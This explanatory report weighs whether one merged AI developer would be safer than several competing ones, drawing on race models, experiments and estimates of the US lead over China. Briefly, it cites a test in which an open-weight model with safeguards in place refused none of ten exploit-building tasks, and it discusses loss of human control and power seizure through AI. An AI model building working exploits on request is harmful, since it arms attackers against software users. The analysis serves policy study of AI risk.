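# Would one monopoly AI developer be safer than several competing ones?

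## What is compared: one developer or several

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each wants to get ahead of the others. Many researchers worry about this competition because a company that expects a rival to overtake it next month has a reason to cut its testing short. If every company reasons this way, they all end up less careful than any of them would like. One remedy would be to have only one developer, which could stop for half a year to fix a problem without being overtaken. Critics reply that such a developer might not bother to stop, that it would have no competitors to spot its mistakes, and that whoever ran it would hold too much power.

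A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, which developers can so far do only imperfectly. A *single developer* is the only organisation that trains the most capable models, and *centralisation* means reducing the number of organisations that train frontier models to one. Strict regulation of several developers is not centralisation, even if the rules leave them little to compete over. Much of the literature also uses the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) for AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas.

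### Who the single developer could be

A single private company could win the whole market. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for the most capable models to move toward monopoly without outside intervention. Training a large model is expensive but running it is cheap, so the average cost falls with each new customer and the largest producer can undercut the others. They also said the market might be large enough to support more than one producer, and three years later it still has more than one.

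A government could instead bring AI development into a single national project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development, and sets out seven features meant to make that less dangerous. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Gibbons (2026) quotes the recommendation in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a critique of nuclear analogies. A national project founded on those terms would be unlikely to slow down, because its mandate would be to race.

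Several governments could also build AGI together. Forethought, a research organisation, published papers and notes on this option in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). One of them, MacAskill's *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English. In an interview about the series, Forethought researchers discuss designs ranging from a project under the United Nations to a US-led coalition. One design borrows from Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, and treats AGI as commercial infrastructure.

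Each of these could cover the whole world, but most of the concrete proposals would create only a *bloc monopoly*, a single developer within one country or alliance that still has rivals abroad. A US national project is a bloc monopoly as long as China keeps training models. The plan that Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is also a bloc monopoly, as is an international coalition without China. A worldwide monopoly needs either China's agreement or a lead so large that rivals no longer matter. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the second route. If AI speeds up AI research enough to cause an "intelligence explosion", the first project to build AGI might grow into a de facto world government, even if nobody intended it.

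Whether a monopoly is global or only national matters a great deal for the main argument in its favour, which is that a developer with no rivals can stop development for as long as it likes. If it has rivals abroad, it can stop only until they catch up, unless it is willing to lose its lead.

### The field in December 2026

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. China has dozens of developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance, and new ones keep appearing. The food-delivery company Meituan entered in June 2026 with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul points out that China would stay at the frontier even if one or two of these companies made serious mistakes. A worldwide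 monopoly would therefore have to absorb or stop dozens of organisations.

How far Chinese developers trail American ones depends on what is measured. The research group Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, from mid-June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which implies a lag of six months. At cyber tasks it was level with an Anthropic model from February, which implies a lag of four months.

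China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at about 3 percent. That figure and an estimate in months can both be right, because an average over easy tests will show almost no gap. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 solved 98.6% of a set of competition problems for high-school students, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 99.5%. When the task was to rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. An estimate in months is more useful for judging how long a leader could wait.

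Observers also disagree about whether China is closing the gap. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that it was. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap could widen to as much as nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output.

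*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the gap that matters for a pause is the one that would exist if American companies slowed down, which may differ from today's gap. Part of China's capability is homegrown, and part comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and, above all, distillation. An American project that slowed down without cutting off those channels would keep helping Chinese developers catch up, but if it also cut them off, they might take longer to catch up than today's gap in months suggests.

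### Who wants the state to take over

The American argument about public control of AI became much louder in 2026 and does not follow party lines. In June President Trump said that the federal government might take equity stakes in leading AI companies, and he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, from the left, wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for a full takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction. A few days later, Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) added that the owners should get no compensation. Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

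Opposition is just as mixed. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accuses Trump's supporters of hypocrisy. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rejects both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He mainly objects that officials would end up deciding which firms deserve support and which technical approaches get built. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

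Most of this debate is about who owns the companies, which is separate from how many there are. If the US government held half of Anthropic and half of OpenAI, they would still be two laboratories with separate managers competing against each other, though a common owner might well tell them to stop. Only merging their work would produce a single developer, and the government has no obvious body to carry out a merger. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, led by four officials, has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

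### A merger to judge

Suppose the US government merges Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI work into one national project, while Chinese developers carry on. This is a bloc monopoly, and it starts with a lead of perhaps six months. The plan would also have to deal with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Unless the government bars them from training frontier models, one of them becomes the new runner-up, and the domestic race starts again.

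Whether the merger would make AI safer depends on the danger in question. One danger is that AI systems do things nobody intended, from ordinary accidents to a loss of human control. The merger would end the rush among the three American companies, but it might also prompt China to speed up or to merge its own developers.

Another danger is that someone could misuse a capable model to attack computer networks or make a weapon. A single project leaves thieves fewer places to steal a model from, but it is also a more valuable target, and Hadshar and Davidson are unsure which effect would be larger. The merger would do nothing about models that Chinese developers give away. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and strip out its safeguards. CAISI found that even with the safeguards in place, the model refused none of ten tasks that involved building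 working exploits for software flaws.

The remaining danger is that a small group, inside either the developer or the government that controls it, uses AI to seize power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warning in January 2026 about authoritarian governments and then writing that the "next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". Hadshar and Davidson lean against centralisation, with much uncertainty, mainly because a merger removes the rivals who might expose or resist such a plot.

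So the merger can be safer in one sense but not in another. A proposal described as "safer" is hard to assess unless readers know which danger it would reduce.

### The early case for a responsible monopolist

In 2023, Vipra and Korinek summarized the case for monopoly among private AI developers. They argued that competition may speed up AI development so much that society has no time to put guardrails in place, and may lead developers to skimp on safety research. "[M]onopolization through a responsible AGI developer is preferable to breakneck competition", they wrote, because it buys time to understand the technology and regulate it. They added that outsiders can monitor a few developers more easily than many. They also noted that a monopolist tends to sell less than a competitive market would. Economists normally count this as a defect, but if a product harms third parties, society may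 want less of it.

The case for a single developer depends largely on that developer being "responsible", which Vipra and Korinek did not take for granted. They noted that some leading companies had said they put safety first but were still under pressure to make a profit. They also saw dangers in monopoly. Monopoly profits could fund a faster advance towards dangerous capabilities, a very large firm could influence its regulator to serve its own interests, and an error in one model that everybody uses could spread through the whole economy. They recommended that governments keep the market open to new entrants and regulate the leading producers like public utilities. Vipra and Korinek described these mechanisms without estimating how large any of them is, so their argument cannot settle whether monopoly or competition is more dangerous.

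### Compared with what?

The recommendation does suggest that a merger should be compared with regulated competition, since almost any monopolist looks good compared with an unregulated race. A government strong enough to merge three of the most powerful companies in the country could presumably also leave them separate and impose the same tests, audits and delays on all of them. If those rules would remove most of the pressure to rush, the merger's added benefit is only that it removes the rest. Competition can also raise standards. Hadshar and Davidson give the examples of companies that scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or build safer products because customers ask for them and can tell the difference.

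Regulated competition depends on regulation that may not arrive. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's ancient tree-creature, who takes a full day to say hello. The worry is fair, but the same slow institutions would have to design and run the merged project.

It is easy to bias this comparison unintentionally by idealizing one side. One mistake is to compare an ideal monopoly, such as a patient and candid national laboratory, with real companies that have investors and launch dates. Vipra and Korinek's sentence can be read this way if one ignores the conditions around it. The reverse mistake is to compare ideal competition with a real monopoly. Thierer does something like this when he compares the market as a process of discovery with the historical failures of government control. Hadshar and Davidson come close to it as well. They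 think it "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of racing among several Western projects, but they have seen no plan nearly robust enough to restrain a single project. Their reason for the difference is that checks on a lone project are policies that the people in charge of it can reverse, whereas rivals exert pressure regardless of policy.

A reasonable safeguard against bias is to assume the same government in both cases. Officials who are too slow or too friendly with industry to regulate three companies will probably not run one of them well. The assumption is imperfect because an owner can see things that a regulator has to ask for, but it removes the worst of that bias.

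With that in place, someone assessing the merger of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI work would need answers to the following:

1. How much danger does the race among the three companies add, and how much of it would remain with Chinese developers still in the running?
2. How long could the merged project pause before one of them caught up?
3. Would its managers spend that time on safety?
4. How did earlier state monopolies over dangerous technology behave, the Soviet nuclear industry above all?
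5. If the project made a serious mistake, who would catch it, and would all its systems share the same flaw?
6. What could a worried engineer do when there is no other frontier developer in the country to work for?
7. Could a regulator say no to the only developer the country has?
8. Who would control the project, and what would stop them from using it to take power?
9. Could the companies get most of the benefit from something smaller, such as a joint safety project or an agreement to slow down together?

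## Estimating the danger that a race adds

Nobody can measure how much danger competition adds to AI development, because we can't observe what would have happened if one organisation had built the same systems alone. Researchers instead use mathematical models and a few experiments in which people or language models race for points. In the mathematical models below, a developer working alone takes less risk than several racing each other. Their results conflict on whether four racers are more dangerous than two, which is roughly the relevant comparison if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google merge their AI work while Chinese developers carry on.

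### The basic race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

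The higher the maximum capability, μ, the more ability matters compared with corner-cutting. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which can easily decide the race if capabilities run from 0 to 1 but hardly matters if they run from 0 to 20.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less odd than it sounds, since a laboratory can know how many chips and researchers it has without knowing how hard the problem is. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team shave its safety by a tiny amount ε:

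- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, because with probability s the winner's AI works and the team gets 1 rather than 1 − e. The gain is therefore ε × se/μ.
- The team was going to win anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The cost is ε/n.

Teams stop reducing safety when the gain from a further reduction equals the loss. This happens when se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en) if μ is below en. If μ is en or more, reducing safety never benefits a team, and every team is perfectly safe.

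With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. The number of teams and their enmity enter the formula only as a product, so four teams with an enmity of 0.5 are as dangerous as two teams with an enmity of 1. If the merger turns a contest between companies into one between two governments, and governments fear a rival's success more than companies do, the added enmity could cancel the benefit of having fewer teams.

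The model by Armstrong and his co-authors does not show whether a monopolist would be careful. Its formulas hold for two or more teams. A lone team would win whatever its score, so it would gain nothing by skimping on safety. It would therefore choose total safety, which makes its disaster risk zero. That result follows from the assumption that teams cut corners only to beat a rival. A real monopolist might hurry because its investors are impatient or a president wants results before an election, and it might be careless without hurrying at all.

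### What the racers know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues solve the same model of the race for two cases, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where each team knows every team's capability. In the table, x is a team's capability and Δ is how far the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's. Safety is capped at 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
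|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise the same plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

The risk here rises as the teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, it is zero when neither team knows either capability, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when both capabilities are public.

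When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can make the race safer. With e = 0.5 and μ = 2, the risk is about 44% for five teams and 19% for two, but when μ is 4, five teams are slightly safer, at about 4.0% against 4.7%. Only weak teams take risks in this version, because strong teams expect to win without them, and adding teams makes it less likely that the winner is weak.

When everything is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-place developer. This is the model's best argument for the merger, because the American companies are close together, while a merged project would lead its nearest rival by perhaps six months (assuming that xAI and Meta do not try to catch up).

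Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, doubted that the team with the best score always wins. They kept the rest of the set-up, with two states, but made the outcome probabilistic. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m is "decisiveness". At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and as m grows without limit, the better score always wins, as in the 2013 model.

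This changes the result on information. When knowledge is public, two rivals both relax if they learn they are far apart, and both cut corners if they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high (above m = 6 in the case they plot), and is safer below that. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the "missile gap". In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range missiles, and Khrushchev encouraged the belief. The United States rushed its own programme, then learned in 1961 that the Soviets had four missiles to its 40.

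Another version of the race model drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter to the outcome, the fewer precautions both sides take, because each gets less of the benefit of its own care. This version fits AI better, since the second-best developer also trains and releases powerful models.

### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

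In the 2013 model, a team can make its AI safer simply by going slower. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes instead that safety uses up resources. Each firm divides a limited stock of resources, such as chips and researchers, between speed and safety. Speed improves the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI, once built, causes a catastrophe.

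In the model, splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms leads each firm to put a larger share of its resources into speed. The industry as a whole then moves faster, and the eventual AGI is more likely to be catastrophic. Merging firms has the opposite effect.

The model also has a critical market size. Below it, a firm can expect reaching AGI to be worth the risk, but above it, a firm races even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the paper, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This would explain why some executives warn about AI in public while spending billions on it.

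Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but the critical size also determines whether they make it safer. In a market with fewer firms than that they can, because each firm has enough to invest in both speed and safety, but in a larger market they add to the danger. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a small market. Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain, and a well-funded merged project would come close to this. But the critical size depends on how good or bad people expect AGI to be, so nobody knows whether a world with one American project and several Chinese developers falls below it.

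Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find two other policies that can help, and neither reduces the number of developers. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals slow down too. A government can also set up its own project that puts safety ahead of speed, which gives the world a safer route to AGI and makes private firms more cautious. A public project with a mandate to race would not bring these benefits.

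### How large the effect could be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how the risk of catastrophe changes with the number of competing labs and the rules they face. Its model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each put half of their computing power into making their AI more capable, get through this period in 18 months, and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe on the way. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusted the model so that three competing labs would choose that speed.

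Slowing down helps because safety research continues in the meantime, so labs reach each level of capability knowing more about how to control it. A lab that delays by a month loses a little because its profits arrive later (0.25% a month) and loses more because a rival becomes likelier to win the market. Against this it sets the reduction in danger, but with three labs it counts only a third of the danger that its own work creates. Gan combines these into a "hurdle", the cut in cumulative hazard that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay:

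hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the market rewards arriving early, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. The hurdle is 5.0% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. If all labs follow a common rule on speed, the hurdle falls to r, which is 0.25% a month.

The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Under a common rule it is 6%. Setting N = 1 in the formula gives a hurdle of r, the same as under a common rule, so a lone lab would behave like three labs under that rule. Unlike the lone team in the 2013 model, it still takes some risk, because it prefers to have its profits sooner.

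The prize and the neglect of other labs' losses both add to the danger, and each adds less without the other. If there were no prize for arriving early, the risk would be 12%. If the prize remained but each lab took full account of the danger from its own research, as it might under very strict liability, the risk would be 33%.

Several of Gan's other results bear on the merger:

- The 6% requires extraordinary patience. Labs would spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, and the takeoff period would last 69 months instead of 18. If they could delay by no more than 12 months, the risk would be 47%. A national project with a six-month lead over China would have even less time to use.
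- One careful lab does not achieve much. If one of the three slows to the 0.06% pace alone, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%.
- Rules about safety spending have limited effect if they leave speed alone. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety rather than 5%, the risk would still be 54%, partly because the labs would respond by racing harder.
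- If every lab published its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too.

All of these numbers depend on the assumed 75%. When Gan starts from 25% instead, a common rule brings the risk down to 3.8%, so racing adds 21 percentage points rather than 69. The 75% and 25% figures come from forecasters' judgments, while surveys of AI researchers report medians of only 5 to 10%. The model does not work for a full-speed risk below about 12%, because no value of κ then makes the labs choose to race at the assumed speed. Readers who think the danger is small can therefore rely on Gan for the direction of the effect but not for its size.

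### Why two racers might be the worst number

A year before co-writing *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Polborn (2025) reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each developer decides how loosely to restrict its technology. If any developer goes past a threshold that nobody knows in advance, everyone suffers a catastrophe, so only the loosest restrictions matter for safety. A developer that is stricter than its rivals gives up part of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all of them end up as loose as the most reckless one wants to be.

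As the number of developers grows beyond two, they become more careful. With many rivals, loosening the restrictions slightly is less likely to win the race, while the harm to the developer from a catastrophe stays almost the same, since being dead is no better in company. Polborn's formula for the chance of catastrophe, in a case where risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, is

1 / (1 + [N²/(N − 1)] × [(1 + π/N)/(απ)])

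where π is now the value of winning compared with the harm of a catastrophe, and α is how strongly the contest favours the leader. If the prize is worth a tenth as much as a catastrophe is bad and α is 30, the risk is 42% for two developers, 39% for three, 35% for four and 32% for five. With α at 3 it goes from 6.7% for two to 4.5% for five. These are the best outcomes that rational developers can sustain. Total recklessness is always possible too, because nobody gains by being the only careful one. A lone developer wins regardless and picks the completely safe level, so here again the model assumes the monopolist's safety.

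A worldwide monopoly would take the number of racers to one. The proposed merger would not. If all Chinese developers count as one racer, it reduces four racers to two, and putting those numbers into the formulas gives the following:

| Model and setting | Four racers | Two racers | One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, nothing known, μ = 1, e = 1 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, own capability known, μ = 4, e = 0.5 | 3.1% | 4.7% | 0% |
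| Polborn, prize 0.1, α = 30 | 35% | 42% | 0% |
| Gan, starting from 75% for three labs | 81% | 53% | 6% |

The rows differ too much in their assumptions to be averaged, but the figures within each row can be compared. Reducing the number of racers to one removes most or all of the danger in every row. Reducing it to two removes about a third of the danger in two rows and increases it in the others.

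Which model fits AI better depends on the decision. When a company divides its chips between training and safety research, it faces the trade-off in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, and having fewer rivals should make it safer. When it decides how much an AI agent may do without human approval, it is closer to the developers in Polborn's model, and the danger depends mostly on how reckless the worst competitor is. Merging three American companies would not remove that competitor if it is in China. The merger might remove it if it is one of the three, provided that its reckless managers do not end up in charge.

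Counting China as one racer also makes the merger look more effective at reducing risk. If two Chinese developers are serious contenders, the merger reduces five racers to three. The risk then falls only from 81% to 75% in Gan's model, and from 80% to 67% in the simplest version of the 2013 race.

Another weakness is that these models leave little room for a merger to change how quickly people learn to make AI safe. Gan fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of the race to AGI, takes the speed of safety learning as given and equal for all players. A merged project could learn faster by putting all its safety researchers on the best available model, or more slowly by losing the variety of approaches that three separate groups pursue. Either effect might be larger than the ones in the table.

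### What people and language models do in a race

The formulas describe rational players, and real people may behave differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play the managers of two competing companies, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or each company won 50 if they were level.

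At the end, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who always chose Unsafe could expect about 109 points in the 10% group, 49 in the 60% group and 12 in the 90% group. A player who also always chose Safe could expect 59.

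The researchers preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk also didn't predict who played Unsafe. In further analysis, they found that people responded to their rival. If two players were level and one had just played Safe, the odds of that player switching to Unsafe were 80 to 90% higher when the rival had just played Unsafe. Players who were ahead tended to take fewer risks and players who were behind took more, though this result was only just significant and depended on what else the analysis included.

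This is some support for the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors, but the researchers found the pattern after their planned tests had failed, so it needs repeating. Fernández Domingos and Han also acknowledge a more basic gap for the question of the merger, which is that they varied the risk but never the competition. Nobody played alone, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the Unsafe play came from having a rival. A reckless winner also ruined only itself, whereas the case for monopoly is about disasters that hit everyone.

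Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, varied the number of competitors, but their players were language models. They ran the same game with seven models and extended it to races of three, four and five players. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily as the number of competitors grew, and the pattern varied with the model and the personality described in the prompt.

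These results are hard to interpret because the models often did not understand the game well. Pham and colleagues gave them 41 test questions and found that a model could recite the rules and still lose track of the score or miscalculate what a choice was worth. Rewording the task without changing the rules also changed how some models played. We can infer little from these results about how a company would behave, but they do show that a race need not get steadily worse with each new entrant, although some of the formulas imply that it would.

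### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People who think that only a merger or a takeover can stop the race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Promises to cooperate don't help, because each side would break them. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the label is wrong if the danger is large enough.

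Its argument uses two countries that can each build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. A country that builds keeps control of its AI with probability 1 − q and gains W, while the other loses the same amount. With probability q it loses control, and both suffer a much larger loss D. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, so on average their wins and losses cancel, leaving only the expected loss from losing control.

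If its rival builds, a developer always does better by building too, since the danger is there anyway. If the rival pauses, building is worth (1 − q)W − qD, where q is the chance that building ends in doom, W is the value of winning and D is the harm of doom. This is negative when q is above W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a "stag hunt", named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone, and who will each hunt the stag if sure that the other will. Neither side wants to break an agreement to pause if it is sure that the other will keep it, but it is difficult to be sure.

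A post on the AI Impacts blog distinguishes between people racing and their incentives actually favouring a race. It compares AI companies to cities hurrying to pull Trojan horses through their own gates before their enemies can get one. *The Selfish Moratorium*, which summarises a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to stop work on superintelligence.

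One reader of the LessWrong essay pointed out that a leader might value winning more than the arithmetic suggests, because superintelligence could let people live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age, and that this raises the threshold. RAND, an American research organisation, built its own model of the choice to accelerate and came to the less hopeful view that incentives will keep favouring acceleration.

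The essay also answers the common worry that a country which pauses while its rival secretly builds would lose everything. It correctly notes that the threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be, but a worse loss does mean that a pause requires more trust. When q is 20% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the essay's payoffs imply that a country should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause too. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, that figure rises to 71%. So even if the payoffs make a race a stag hunt, governments that fear each other can still find it very hard to stop.

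Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar division with a more realistic model, in which two firms can change speed at any time and watch each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and danger begins when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is high, constant racing is no longer stable, and the firms can settle into advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout, but that difference is enough to make it race.

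On this view, a merger supplies trust, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would no longer have to wonder what the others are doing once they shared a management. But if the danger is high enough for mutual restraint to work, they could get much of the same benefit by letting each other verify what they are training. The merger would not reassure China, and it could make matters worse. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range, firms can keep to a safe pace only if they discover each other's progress quickly. If a government project kept its best models secret, China would take longer to find out whether the project had slowed down.

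## Estimating how long a single developer could pause

How long a merged American project could pause depends on its lead over Chinese developers, how that lead changes between the merger and the pause, and how fast those developers move once the project stops.

### The pause in months

Only today's lead has been measured. Epoch AI's average is seven months, and CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 imply six months overall and four at cyber tasks. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models".

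Everything else has to be an assumption. Suppose the merged project works for a year before its models become dangerous enough to justify a pause. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google own about equal numbers of chips, the project has three times the computing power of any one of them. It won't be three times as fast, because the extra chips go to less promising experiments and merging takes time. Suppose it is 25% faster than the separate companies were, so its lead grows by three months during the year. If Chinese developers also become 25% faster, they cancel that gain.

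Theft of the newest model could wipe out most of the lead at once. The table counts this risk as one month, the average loss from a one-in-seven chance of losing a seven-month lead.

| | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead at the merger, in months (estimates) | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Gain from pooled computing power over a year (assumed) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Loss to a Chinese speed-up over that year (assumed) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
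| Loss to theft (assumed) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lead when the pause begins | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Chinese speed during the pause, with today's as 1 (assumed) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| **Months until China catches up** | **0** | **4.8** | **15** |

In the middle case, the project can stop for about five months, or it can slow to half of today's American pace and stay ahead for eight months. In the short case, bureaucracy cancels out the benefit of pooling, and China catches up before the pause begins.

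China's speed matters at least as much as today's lead. Suppose the project cut off smuggled chips, stolen models and distillation, and Chinese developers fell to three-quarters of their present speed. A seven-month lead would then grow to 13 months during the year and last for more than 17 months. That is the best case for the merger as far as the lead is concerned. But nobody knows how much Chinese progress depends on American models, and the government could close the same channels without merging the developers.

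If one American company paused alone today, it would have less time than in the middle case, because Amodei also writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The merger might therefore add a few months, or none if xAI or Meta kept going outside it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could gain about as much time by pausing together as separate companies. If they led China by seven months, lost one month of that lead to theft, and China did not speed up, they would have six months.

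Whether five or six months is enough depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and thought that developers could use that time to make a disaster much less likely. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that such a long slowdown probably requires an international agreement.

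Amodei is more relaxed about China. According to the summary of his argument in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. On the numbers above, the lead is large enough for precautions that take a few months, but of the three cases in the table, only the long one allows for Amodei's extra year.

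### How China might respond to a merger

The assumption that China would speed up comes from Hadshar and Davidson's paper for Forethought. They start with the argument for merging, which is that by pooling its computing power, the United States would speed up AI development now and gain a longer lead, so it could go more slowly later. They think the best time to go slowly is between human-level and superintelligent AI, when AI first threatens human survival and safety work is especially valuable.

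They then give several reasons why the lead might not grow. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic, and with fewer separate groups it might have fewer new ideas. China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps faster and more efficiently. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips are made. Hadshar and Davidson guess that the race between the two countries would intensify, though they say they could be wrong if China lacks the chips to compete or if the American merger goes surprisingly smoothly.

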